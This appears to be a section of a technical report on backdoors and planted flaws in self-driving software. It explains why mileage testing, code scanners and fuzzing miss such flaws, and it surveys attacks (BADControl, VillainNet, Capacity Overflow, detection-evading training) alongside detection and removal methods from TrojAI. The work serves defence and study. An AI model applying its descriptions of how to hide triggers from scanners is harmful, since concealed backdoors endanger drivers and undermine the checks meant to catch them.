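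In the first two cases, the alleged culprit is the manufacturer, which can approve and sign its own code and decide what to tell regulators. These cases therefore don't show that an employee or intruder could get a flaw past a carmaker that was trying to stop them. An employee did plant a kill switch at Eaton, but not in a vehicle. Bosch's role is more relevant to the supply chain because it shows that a hidden function can arrive inside a supplier's product, although Volkswagen, the customer, switched the function on itself.

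The cases also show that finding hidden functions depends heavily on outsiders being able to read the software. Contag and colleagues could find Volkswagen's detector because they could get the firmware and because the detector was ordinary code with readable comparisons. Buyers can sometimes negotiate for access to software, as Newag points out when it blames operators for not acquiring licences. But even full access would not make a neural network readable in the way that ordinary code is.

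None of the three cases involves a perception model. Dede and colleagues knew of no threats to vehicle AI outside theory and the laboratory, but their assessment is five years old and doesn't cover later cases. A real case might also be hard to recognise. If a sticker caused a car to run a stop sign and crash, the crash would look much like the result of an ordinary perception error, and investigators might never think to test the sign with and without the sticker.

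## Why ordinary testing misses planted flaws

Developers test driving software on roads and in simulation, and they run tools that check the code for mistakes. These methods work well on defects that show up by chance. But someone who plants a flaw picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to produce, so tests can miss it even if they would catch an equally dangerous accidental flaw.

### What clean miles prove

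Suppose a driving system has a small probability p of failing in any given mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If failures occur independently at a rate of p per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−pn), which is about 5% when pn equals 3. A tester who has seen no failure in n miles can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. For three million miles without a failure, that limit is about one failure per million miles.

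Traffic deaths are so rare that it takes a great many miles of test-driving to show that a self-driving fleet is as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when researchers at RAND, a policy institute, studied the problem. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Estimating the fleet's death rate would take even more driving, because a count of k random events typically varies by about √k. An estimate accurate to within 20%, at the same confidence, requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. In RAND's report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries,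 and that test-driving alone could not supply this evidence.

Paddock said in Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. Fleets are now large enough to make the smaller of these distances realistic. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 13 months, but this would happen after release, with passengers on board. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven before a flaw was introduced provide no evidence about it.

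Even unlimited test mileage would not show that a vehicle is safe from a planted flaw. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, Thomas (2016) pointed out that miles driven without failure are evidence of reliability only "under the same range and frequency of conditions". An attacker breaks that assumption by changing how often one condition occurs.

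Suppose the sticker that triggers a backdoor turns up by chance once per trillion miles, and a developer drives 100 million test miles. The test cars have about a 0.01% chance of meeting the sticker. After a clean test, the developer concludes that the failure rate is below 3 per 100 million miles. This is correct, since chance encounters with the sticker cause failures 30,000 times less often than that. To have a 95% chance of meeting the sticker at least once, the test cars would have to drive 3 trillion miles, roughly as far as all American motorists drive in a year.

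An attacker who puts a sticker on just one stop sign can make backdoored software misread that sign on, say, 90% of approaches, whatever the software's average failure rate.

The test cars might also encounter the trigger without anyone recognising it. If the software misreads one stop sign in 10,000 for ordinary reasons, and the test fleet passes five million stop signs, engineers will have about 500 such misreadings to explain, and one more caused by a trigger sticker would not stand out.

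### Test recognition and code coverage

Volkswagen's emissions software had to recognise tests because it misbehaved on most other trips. A sticker backdoor doesn't need test recognition, because the sticker will almost certainly be absent from the tests, but an attacker could add it as a precaution. A trigger set for a date after release cannot activate during pre-release tests that use the real date. A perception model might also learn to respond to a sticker only in real camera images, which usually differ from simulated ones in noise and texture. Testers could then try thousands of stickers in a simulator and see no effect. This attack is hypothetical, but the sticker that worked only on a red car shows that a network can learn to require two conditions at once.

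Another common measure of testing is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. It can expose a planted flaw in ordinary code. Davis Lu's kill switch at Eaton locked out other users only when his account was no longer active, so a coverage report would probably have listed the lockout code as never run. An engineer could then have asked what it was for.

Coverage gives no such warning about a neural network. The program performs almost the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing it on a single picture of an empty road can run nearly all of its lines. In the earlier example of a hidden trigger, the program multiplies the sticker signal by its weight for every image, even when the signal is zero, so a coverage tool would count that line as tested. The condition that makes the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is in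 the weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

The same is true of a PID controller. Its whole formula runs many times a second, and a flaw in its three constants changes none of the code.

### A backdoor in cruise control and lane keeping

The *BADControl* attack, which Burbano and colleagues published at USENIX Security in 2026, exploits this by altering the recordings that engineers use to tune a controller's constants. They tested it on PID controllers and on linear-quadratic regulators (LQRs). An LQR takes several measurements, such as the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed, multiplies each error by a constant and adds the results.

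The altered controller overreacts to one rhythm, much as small pushes build up a large movement in a child's swing only if they come at the right moments. Control engineers describe this with the gain, the factor by which a system amplifies a disturbance at a given frequency. The attacker alters the recordings to raise the highest gain at any frequency:

peak gain = maximum of |G(ω)| over all frequencies ω

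Here G(ω) is the response of the car and its controller at frequency ω. To make the change hard to notice, the attacker limits how many values to alter and by how much, and keeps the controller stable, meaning that disturbances die away in normal driving. In one lane-keeping test, changing 10% of the values, each by no more than a thousandth of the largest value in the data, raised the peak gain from 1 to about 2.5.

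Burbano and colleagues tested adaptive cruise control in CARLA with three cars in a line. The attacker drove the first car, the second had clean cruise control, and the third had the backdoored controller. The attacker repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The second car did the same, and the third overreacted and hit the second. The attacker was not involved in the crash and could drive on.

| Test | Clean controllers | Backdoored PID | Backdoored LQR |
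|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: crashes with attacker's peak acceleration at 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 0% | 33% | 78% |
| Cruise control: crashes with attacker's peak acceleration at 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lane keeping: share of the car's width that crossed the line | 0% | 62% | 43% |

In one run, the cars were travelling at 72 km/h with 15-metre gaps when the attacker braked. After 5.5 seconds the attacker accelerated, but the last car kept braking and began to speed up only at 7 seconds. At 11 seconds the attacker braked again. The last car was still accelerating and reached 100 km/h before it slowed down, too late to avoid hitting the middle car at a relative speed of about 19 km/h.

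The 100% rate applies only to forceful manoeuvres. A car accelerating at 5 metres per second squared goes from a standstill to 100 km/h in under six seconds, and other drivers would notice a car that repeatedly accelerated and braked that hard. With gentler manoeuvres, the attack on the PID controller failed two times out of three. The attacker's manoeuvres did not have to be exact, however. Random errors of up to 0.6 metres per second squared in the attacker's acceleration did not reduce the number of crashes, and with errors of up to 1 metre per second squared, about 60% of the crashes still occurred.

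In the lane-keeping test, regularly spaced patches on the road made the car's measured position swing from side to side. The 2.09-metre-wide car went about 1.3 metres over the line with the backdoored PID controller and about 0.9 metres with the LQR. Burbano and colleagues had set the strength of the disturbance so that a car with a clean controller would just touch the line, which counts as 0%. The zero for clean controllers is therefore less informative than how much further the backdoored car went under the same disturbance.

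They also tried the cruise-control attack on small robot vehicles travelling at 1 metre per second. The backdoored robot crashed in half the runs with the mildest manoeuvre and in all the runs with stronger ones, while the clean robot never crashed. They did not test a full-size car. Their simulated cars also had no separate collision-avoidance system, such as an independent emergency brake, which might have prevented some of the crashes.

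### Why an automated search found almost nothing

Falsification is an automated search in simulation for situations that make a vehicle violate a safety requirement. It should do better than mileage testing because it actively looks for failures. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) built Acero, a falsification tool that looks for ways another driver could make an autonomous vehicle fail without attracting much blame. They took seven requirements from the US road-safety regulator's documents, wrote them as logical formulas, and used distance and time to collision to measure how close the vehicle came to violating them.

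Acero discovered 219 attacks on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and 122 on Autoware, and 73.3% of these attacks led to a collision. Song and colleagues tested publicly available software and did not add a backdoor to it.

Burbano and colleagues gave Acero control of the attacker's car in the cruise-control scenario and ran it 30 times against each backdoored controller, for more than 15 hours per controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. They don't report how Acero performed against the clean controllers, so the backdoor may not have caused that crash.

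Acero failed because of how it chose each move. It measured danger by

time to collision = gap between the cars / speed at which the gap is closing

A 15-metre gap closing at 3 metres per second gives a time to collision of 5 seconds. At every step, Acero simulated the next moment under different combinations of throttle and brake and kept the one with the shortest time to collision.

The *BADControl* manoeuvre can't be built this way. When the attacker accelerates while the last car is still braking, the gap between the last two cars grows and the time to collision rises. This apparently safer phase is necessary because it makes the last car speed up just before the middle car brakes again. Acero rejected such moves because they made a crash less likely in the next moment, so it could get stuck on a weaker attack when a stronger one required temporarily lowering the risk.

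The experiment is good evidence that a capable tool can miss a planted flaw, but it doesn't show that falsification must fail. A search that scored whole manoeuvres could accept a temporary increase in time to collision. Even a simple sweep might work. Trying 50 rhythms at 10 strengths, in six combinations of speed and gap, would take 3,000 simulations. At 15 seconds each, they would take one computer 12.5 hours in real time, less than Acero was given for either controller.

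An engineer with a model of the car could also calculate the gain at every frequency without simulating traffic. Carmakers already have a reason to do this, because cruise control that amplifies changes in speed makes stop-and-go traffic worse. The backdoored LQR for cruise control had a peak gain of about 5.2, which this check should reveal. The PID controller's peak gain was about 1.5, which would be easier to overlook.

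This transparency limits what the experiment shows about the stop-sign backdoor. *BADControl* targets control, whereas the stop-sign backdoor targets perception. A PID controller has three constants, but a perception model can have millions of parameters, and no simple formula lists everything it might respond to.

Burbano and colleagues also propose two defences for engineers to apply when they derive the constants. One is regularisation, which penalises large constants. It reduced the peak gain in three of four cases, such as from about 2.5 to 1.5 for the lane-keeping PID controller, but not for the cruise-control LQR. In the LQR, the penalty acts on an intermediate step of the calculation, so the finished controller can still strongly amplify one frequency.

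For LQRs they therefore propose robust optimisation. The engineer chooses a limit for the peak gain and assumes that an attacker may have altered each recorded value by up to a certain amount. The method then looks for a controller that stays below the limit for every alteration up to that size. This creates infinitely many conditions, but a theorem from control theory turns them into a single condition that standard software can handle. In the cruise-control test, the protected controller behaved almost like a clean one despite the poisoned data. The guarantee fails if the attacker altered the data by more than the engineer assumed, and it doesn't protect against an insider who edits the finished constants.

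### What code scanners and fuzzers find

Static analysis tools read source code without running it and flag patterns that often cause problems. In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used one of these tools, CodeQL, on 20 releases of Autoware, Apollo and the simulator AirSim. They searched for 37 types of weakness and found 12 of them. Integer overflows made up 59.6% of the findings and poor input checking 16.1%. Many of the weaknesses persisted for more than six months.

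An integer overflow occurs when a result is too large for its storage and wraps round, often to a small number. Cheng and colleagues found one in Autoware code that checks whether a rectangle fits inside an image. The code adds the rectangle's position to its width and compares the sum with the image's width. If the sum wraps round, a rectangle that is far too wide passes the check. Within a month, Autoware's developers fixed the two overflows that the researchers had reported.

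This looks like an ordinary programming mistake, as do most of the other findings, largely because these tools search for known types of mistake. CodeQL has a query for hidden functionality, but Cheng and colleagues list it only for JavaScript, and 92% of Autoware is written in C++. They list no C++ query for hard-coded passwords either. A planted condition may contain no unsafe code for a tool to flag. For example, an instruction to ignore the emergency brake after 1 March is valid code, and a general-purpose scanner cannot detect that the carmaker never wanted it.

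Scanners also produce many alerts, and they disagree with one another. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Haque, Erfan and colleagues scanned three open-source systems with Flawfinder for C and C++, Bandit for Python, and Semgrep for both.

| System | Weaknesses flagged by Flawfinder and Bandit | Weaknesses flagged by Semgrep | Semgrep alerts about outside libraries |
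|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 725 | 71 | 91 |
| openpilot | 1,489 | 57 | 1 |
| Autoware Core | 35 | 7 | 0 |

For openpilot, Flawfinder and Bandit together flagged 26 times as many weaknesses as Semgrep. The researchers warn that such tools raise false alarms and miss real weaknesses. If one of the 1,489 alerts concerned a planted flaw, a reviewer would have little reason to treat it differently from the rest. The alerts about outside libraries cover only known vulnerabilities.

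These tools are more useful against a planted flaw that imitates an ordinary bug. A missing length check can trigger the same alert whether a programmer forgot the check or left it out on purpose, and adding it removes the danger in either case.

Fuzzing complements static analysis by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes or memory errors. In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026), Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues tried to automate fuzzing for Autoware. They first used static analysis to find 740 places where outside data might affect an important decision. Two language models then wrote 2,960 small test programs to feed altered data into those places.

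Only 652 of the test programs got as far as fuzzing, and each ran for 60 seconds. Of these, 37 crashed, but every crash was in substitute code that the language models had written in place of real parts of Autoware. The study confirmed no weaknesses, but it rightly doesn't conclude that Autoware is secure, since most of the tests never reached Autoware's code. Both language models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the study doesn't show what the strongest current models could do. It also explicitly excluded tampering with code, models or the build process, so it wasn't a search for planted flaws.

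Even a perfect fuzzer could miss a backdoor, because a program that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign doesn't crash. The fuzzer would also have to produce the trigger. If the trigger is a secret 64-bit number, a fuzzer that makes a million guesses a second would need about 585,000 years to try every possibility. Modern fuzzers can often find the number by observing which value the program compares the input with, but an attacker can prevent that by storing only a cryptographic hash of the number.

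*DriveFuzz* (2022) addresses the first of these difficulties by testing a complete driving system and using the quality of its driving to guide the search. A tool like this could notice a car running a stop sign even if the software doesn't crash. But it was designed to find bugs, and it would still have to test the sign with the right sticker on it to expose a flaw that the sticker triggers.

### Which triggers a better search could find

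Developers could search more widely through simulated scenarios, and for some triggers this would probably be enough. Success depends mainly on how many conditions the trigger combines. Suppose a simulator varies many features of a scene, such as the weather, the colour of the nearest car and the object on its roof, and each feature has ten values. If the trigger requires particular values for k of these features, a random scene contains it with probability 10⁻ᵏ. By the same reasoning as for clean miles, testers need about 3 × 10ᵏ scenes for a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

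For two conditions, this is 300 scenes, and each further condition multiplies the number by ten. Four conditions take 30,000 scenes, which a developer could run in a day or two on a few computers. Eight take 300 million, which at 15 seconds each would keep 1,000 computers busy for more than seven weeks.

| Trigger | Could a scenario search find it? | What the search would have to do |
|---|---|---|
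| A rhythm of speeding up and slowing down | Probably | Try whole manoeuvres instead of choosing one step at a time |
| A bag on a car roof | Probably | Put various objects on the roofs of simulated cars |
| Two cones in a set arrangement | Perhaps | Vary the distance and angle between the cones |
| A date | Yes, if the software takes the date from the simulator | Set the clock to each day in turn |
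| A plain yellow sticker on a sign | Probably | Try simple shapes in many colours, sizes and positions |
| A sticker with a detailed pattern | Very unlikely | Guess the pattern |

Testers would not need the attacker's exact roof bag, because other luggage usually hid the car too. Nor would they need the exact yellow rider from *BadDreamer*, since other yellow objects sometimes had the same effect. A search could follow up on these partial failures by trying more yellow objects, and so get closer to the real trigger.

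A detailed sticker may offer no such clues. If its pattern is a 10 by 10 grid of squares in eight possible colours, there are 8¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. The network may also respond to similar patterns, so the share that triggers the flaw may be much larger than one in 10⁹⁰. But if the network reads the sign correctly with nearly every other sticker, failed attempts don't help testers choose which sticker to try next.

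A simulator also can't expose a flaw that stays inactive when the software processes simulated images. To find such a flaw, testers would have to use recorded camera images or a real car, and they can try far fewer combinations that way.

To find a backdoor triggered by a patterned sticker, testers need more than the model's output. They can search the model's internals for signs of a trigger, but theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors can evade even this search.

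## Methods for finding and removing hidden triggers in a model

A tester who has a model's weights can compute which changes to an image push the output towards "speed limit", rather than guessing the pattern on a sticker. They can also look for neurons that stay inactive on ordinary roads. The main methods need different kinds of access, and each relies on an assumption that an attacker may be able to violate.

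| Method | What the tester needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights and some clean images | The trigger is large or diffuse, or doesn't lead to one fixed label |
| Inspecting activations | The weights, and ideally the training images | Triggered and clean images produce similar signals inside the network |
| Inspecting weights with a trained classifier | The weights, and many models known to be clean or backdoored | The model differs from those examples |
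| Comparing with an independent model | A second model from a separate source | Both models learned from the same poisoned data, or no test image contains the trigger |
| Checking inputs at run time | The images or internal signals in the moving car | The triggered image looks no stranger than other rare images |

### Reconstructing the trigger

For each label, Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes a network output that label on a set of clean images. This can reveal a backdoor because a small sticker is enough to make a backdoored network classify every sign as a speed-limit sign, whereas a clean network would do so only if someone painted over much of each image.

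The search adjusts a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep it) to 1 (replace it), and a pattern p, which holds the replacement colours. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

and for label t the search minimises

Σ loss(f(x′), t) + α × Σ m

The first sum runs over the clean images and is small when the network gives them all the label t. The second adds up the mask's values, and α sets how heavily the search penalizes a large patch. The calculation works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts the mask and pattern and keeps the weights fixed.

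An outlier test then compares the patch sizes. If five labels need patches of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels, the median is 100. The distances from the median are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 80, and their own median is 10. The anomaly index is

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance)

where the constant puts the result on the same scale as a standard deviation. The 20-pixel patch scores 5.4. Neural Cleanse treats a label as suspicious if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

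This works only if one small patch produces one label. Gu and colleagues also built networks in which the trigger produced a random wrong label, so there is no single target label to find. A search over all signs at once can also miss a backdoor that affects only stop signs, because it looks for a patch that changes the label of every sign. The tester can search each pair of original and target labels separately, but 43 types of sign require 1,806 searches.

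Much of the later work on this problem came from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes K-Arm, a faster version of the search. K-Arm works on one label at a time for a few steps and favours labels whose patches are already small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner.

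Object detectors are harder to scan than sign classifiers because they output many boxes per image, and the tester doesn't know which box the trigger affects. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model when TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a TrojAI team, takes a few hundred seconds. It starts by selecting a few likely pairs of objects, such as a real stop sign and a false speed-limit sign. It places a patch near the first object and adjusts it for a few steps to change all the boxes at once, then continues only with the boxes that respond most. It also restricts the patch to a polygon, on the reasoning that physical triggers are usually things someone can stick on an object.

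Clean networks can have small triggers too. If most cows in a network's training pictures stand on grass, the network may partly rely on the grass to recognize cows, and some patches exploit such shortcuts. Reese and colleagues call these patches natural Trojans, and they cause many false alarms in scanners. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, is designed to separate them from planted triggers. It swaps neurons' signals between pictures of two types of sign until the labels swap too, which identifies the neurons that normally distinguish the signs. If a reconstructed patch works mostly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17 to 41%. A carmaker should probably repair even a natural trigger, since someone could print it and put it on a sign.

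Attackers can also train a network to make its trigger harder to find. GRASP, an attack built by one TrojAI team, keeps the backdoor working but changes how the network responds to images close to the triggered one, so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger.

### Inspecting activations and weights

Testers can look for neurons that respond only to a trigger, like those in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector. But a tester who doesn't have the trigger would see only that these neurons are inactive, and clean networks have inactive neurons too.

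The search is easier if the tester has the training images. In a method called activation clustering, the tester runs all the images with one label through the network, records the signals near the output and uses them to sort the images into two groups. If some images labeled "speed limit" actually show stop signs with yellow stickers, they may form their own group, which the tester can then inspect. But if a dishonest contractor has put 200 of these stop signs among 50,000 speed-limit signs, they make up only 0.4% of the images, and the sorting may instead separate day images from night images.

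Weight inspection doesn't require any images. A simple test adds up the final-layer weights that lead to each label. The target label often has an unusually large sum because the network must assign it to any image that contains the trigger. In the earlier hidden-trigger example, the sticker signal had a weight of 12 in the speed-limit score, which would stand out among small weights. A backdoor that affects only one type of sign may change the weights less.

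More elaborate versions calculate many statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the extreme values. An ordinary classifier then learns from hundreds of example networks which statistics indicate a backdoor. A carmaker would need to train many clean and backdoored copies of its own kind of detector, which would be expensive.

Weights are also difficult to compare across networks because rearranging the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A weight in one network may therefore have no counterpart in the same position in another. One TrojAI team sorted the weights by size before comparing them. This raised the detection score from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign networks trained from random starting weights. For one group of street-sign networks adapted from public models, it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80, probably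 because their neurons were still in a similar order and sorting discarded that information.

Each score is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### How well detection works

For TrojAI's tests, teams submitted their software to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran it on its own computers on models the teams had never seen. The table gives the scores for the models closest to road perception.

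| Models | Trigger reconstruction, best score | Weight inspection, range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.51 to 0.75 |

Weight inspection did much worse in the second test of object detectors than in the first. The first test used only two network designs and one dataset, so a classifier could learn to tell clean networks of those kinds from backdoored ones. The second used more designs and several datasets. A carmaker's detector will probably differ even more from the networks the classifier was trained on, so the second test is the better guide, and its results support using trigger reconstruction.

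These results are more than three years old. TrojAI's later rounds tested other kinds of models, including malware detectors and language models, so they don't show how well scanners work on newer object detectors.

A carmaker also can't tell from an AUC how many backdoors a scanner would catch. ODSCAN reports an average accuracy of 94% on 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored. If that accuracy holds for both backdoored and clean models, the scanner would catch 94% of backdoors and wrongly flag 6% of clean models. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, scanning a thousand models would then flag about 60 clean ones along with the backdoored one.

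Trigger reconstruction produces a patch that testers can print and put on a stop sign to see whether the car still stops. This is an advantage over weight inspection, which produces only a score. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight inspection as a fast first check, then trigger reconstruction to confirm anything flagged.

TrojAI also planted backdoors in software that chooses actions. In one simulation, a wheeled robot with lidar drove to a green target and avoided a red obstacle. When other moving objects flanked or tailed it in a set formation, it headed for the obstacle. This trigger is a pattern of movement, as in *BadControl*'s attack on cruise control, so a scanner that looks for stickers would not find it. One team instead measured how strongly each part of an agent's view pushed it towards or away from each action. In a simpler simulated world containing lava, clean agents had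 strong signals steering them away from the lava and backdoored agents did not. The best TrojAI scores in that world were 1.00, but a city street is far more complicated.

### Second models and checks in the car

A carmaker can train or buy a second sign-reading model and compare its answers with the first one's. If the second model came from different data, labellers and starting weights, it would be unlikely to have the same backdoor. But ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so on those images the two models would disagree only because of ordinary mistakes.

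Comparing two sign-reading models is more useful in cars on the road. If one outputs "stop" and the other "speed limit", the car can slow down and save the image for engineers. This comparison detects the backdoor only when someone uses it, but it requires no assumption about the trigger's size or shape. However, if each model independently misreads 1% of signs, they will disagree on about 2%, and the planner must handle all those cases safely.

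STRIP, another run-time check, needs only one model. It blends the incoming image with several unrelated images and runs the network on each blend. Blending an ordinary stop sign separately with a tree, a bus and a shopfront should produce varied predictions. If a trigger is strong enough to dominate the blends, the prediction stays the same, and STRIP flags the image. The check requires several extra runs per image and misses triggers that blending disrupts.

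A TrojAI team trained a separate network to spot suspicious pictures by comparing the signals each incoming picture produces inside the model with those from 300 reference pictures. The network learned from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. When it rejected suspicious pictures, the attack succeeded 20% of the time, and the backdoored models read 84% of clean pictures correctly. When it tried to correct the signals inside the model, the attack succeeded 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 96%. In a separate test with reference pictures from a different source, attack success rose from 18% to 29%. The method therefore needs reference pictures that closely resemble what the car sees, as well as backdoored models to learn from.

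### Flaws outside the tested configuration

All these methods test a model in a particular configuration. Some networks can run in many configurations, and an attacker can restrict the backdoor to a few of them.

A SuperNet is a large network containing many smaller subnetworks that share its weights. A car could use a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly in a storm and a small, fast one in clear weather. Some SuperNets contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks. Because the subnetworks share weights, an ordinary backdoor spreads to nearly all of them, so testing any one would usually reveal it.

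*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) confines the backdoor to subnetworks close to one the attacker chose. During training, the method measures each subnetwork's distance from that target, for example by how many weights they share or how much computation they need. The team tested it on two SuperNets with German traffic signs and a set of small everyday images, and report an attack success rate of about 99%. In their main example, the trigger was a black square on a sign, and nearly all other subnetworks responded to it no more often than by chance. Oygenblik writes in *villainnet presented at ccs 25* that the conference's reviewers of research code awarded the project their badge for reproducible results.

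A tester who picks subnetworks at random would need to check 66 on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. An average of 66 implies that each pick has about a 1.5% chance of success. A tester who stopped after 66 would miss the backdoor about 37% of the time, and would need nearly 200 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. At ten minutes each, 200 checks would take about 33 hours on one computer, which is substantial but manageable for a carmaker.

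The carmaker may not need to scan randomly chosen subnetworks, because it knows how the car selects them, as the attacker must. If the car uses only 20, engineers can scan them all. A car that could select any of billions would be much harder to test, which is a good reason to limit the choice.

In August 2026 another attack exploited the number of images a network processes at once. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, studied mixture-of-experts vision models. These cut each image into patches and send each patch to a few of several small networks, called experts. To keep computation predictable, each expert accepts at most

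C = (N / E) × c

patches, where N is the number of patches in the batch, E is the number of experts and c is a setting called the capacity factor. Patches over the limit skip the expert.

The researchers trained an early layer to respond to a bright square in the corner of the image. They then trained a later layer to cancel that response, but only when its experts received all their patches. They configured the later layer to reduce its capacity when batches were large and to drop the most important patches first. As a result, the later layer hid the backdoor in small batches but stopped cancelling the response in large ones.

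| Network and images | Attack success, batches of up to 32 | Attack success, batches of 128 | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE, everyday objects | 8.9% | 87.0% | 1.94 |
| V-MoE, traffic signs | 8.4% | 81.6% | 2.05 |
| Swin-MoE, everyday objects | 3.1% | 83.6% | 1.37 |
| Swin-MoE, traffic signs | 8.5% | 76.1% | 2.62 |

Zou and colleagues ran four defences with small batches and ample capacity, settings at which the backdoor was inactive. Neural Cleanse scored above its threshold of 2 for both traffic-sign networks but pointed to the wrong label. STRIP, activation clustering and a pruning method also missed the backdoor. These results show that testers need to use the same settings as the finished product, but not that the defences would fail under those settings. Zou and colleagues recommend repeating tests across batch sizes and capacity settings.

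Batch size matters less here than the headline result suggests. The limit C grows in proportion to the number of patches, so a larger batch alone doesn't leave the experts with less room. The overflow happens because the attacker lowers c. The attacker also has the model drop the most important patches first, the reverse of a published method that skips the least important ones. Both changes are in readable configuration code, where a reviewer could question them. Restoring the normal order would weaken the attack but not stop it, since the attack still succeeded 69% of the time on V-MoE and 42% on Swin-MoE with that order, at the lowest capacity used for everyday objects.

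Neither study tested a vehicle. A car with eight cameras would have to collect 16 frames from each to fill a batch of 128, which would take about half a second at 30 frames per second. Few designers would accept that delay, although an attacker who controls the configuration could set a lower threshold.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors would escape any practical test. They proved two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

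If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that testers can't feasibly detect by submitting inputs and reading outputs, without looking inside the model. A signature is secure if nobody can feasibly forge it without the secret key. The backdoored model changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to find even a single input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ.

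In the second, the tester can also see all the weights and the training data. This result covers a simpler type of model, which passes the input through many randomly chosen cosine functions and combines the results. The malicious trainer uses honest data and the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the functions so that one particular small change to the input shifts each of them by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every function's output and so reverses the model's decision. To tell these functions from truly random ones, the tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

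The first result gives a carmaker a strong reason not to accept a supplier's model that it can only query, because no number of test images would rule out such a backdoor. The result does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden if the carmaker can open the model file, where a signature check might be visible as extra operations, like the branch that ShadowLogic added.

The second result rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. Its proof covers models much simpler than modern object detectors, which have many trained layers, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in such a detector can be undetectable. Some backdoors can still be detected, and TrojAI's teams found many. Both constructions also need precise numerical changes to the input, which would be hard to produce with a sticker seen through a moving camera.

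A carmaker that trains its own models has further protection against the second attack, which requires control over the random numbers used in training. The carmaker can generate these numbers through a process that no single employee controls, and keep a record of them. Training again with fresh random numbers would remove this backdoor. These measures don't help if the training labels are poisoned, and a carmaker that starts from another company's network hasn't controlled all of the training.

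### Removing a backdoor

Testers who have reconstructed a trigger can train the model to ignore it by adding it to many images and keeping the correct labels. FeatureRE, a TrojAI method that looks for the trigger in the network's internal signals as well as in the image, reduced attack success to 0.26% in its developers' tests on standard image sets. Retraining this way can leave a second, undiscovered trigger in place.

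Engineers can use pruning without knowing the trigger. They delete neurons that stay idle on clean images, hoping that these are the ones that respond to the sticker. Fine-pruning adds a round of training on clean images to recover accuracy lost to pruning. Both methods depend on the backdoor using separate neurons, but an attacker can train the network to use the same neurons for the backdoor and ordinary signs.

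TrojAI scored removal methods by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

Here A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the clean accuracies. If treatment cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, the score is 0.85. On image classifiers, a simple form of pruning scored only 0.52. The attack still succeeded 24% of the time, and the treated models classified 71% of clean images correctly. The same pruning left models that had no backdoor with only 51% accuracy, so a carmaker couldn't safely prune every model as a precaution.

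Fine-tuning on clean images removed HiddenLayer's crude backdoor but not ShadowLogic, and Gu and colleagues' backdoor partly survived retraining of the final layers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change the relevant weights very little, because clean images never activate the backdoor and so produce no errors from it for training to correct. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can restructure a network so that this kind of training doesn't change it at all, although this adds a layer that an engineer might notice.

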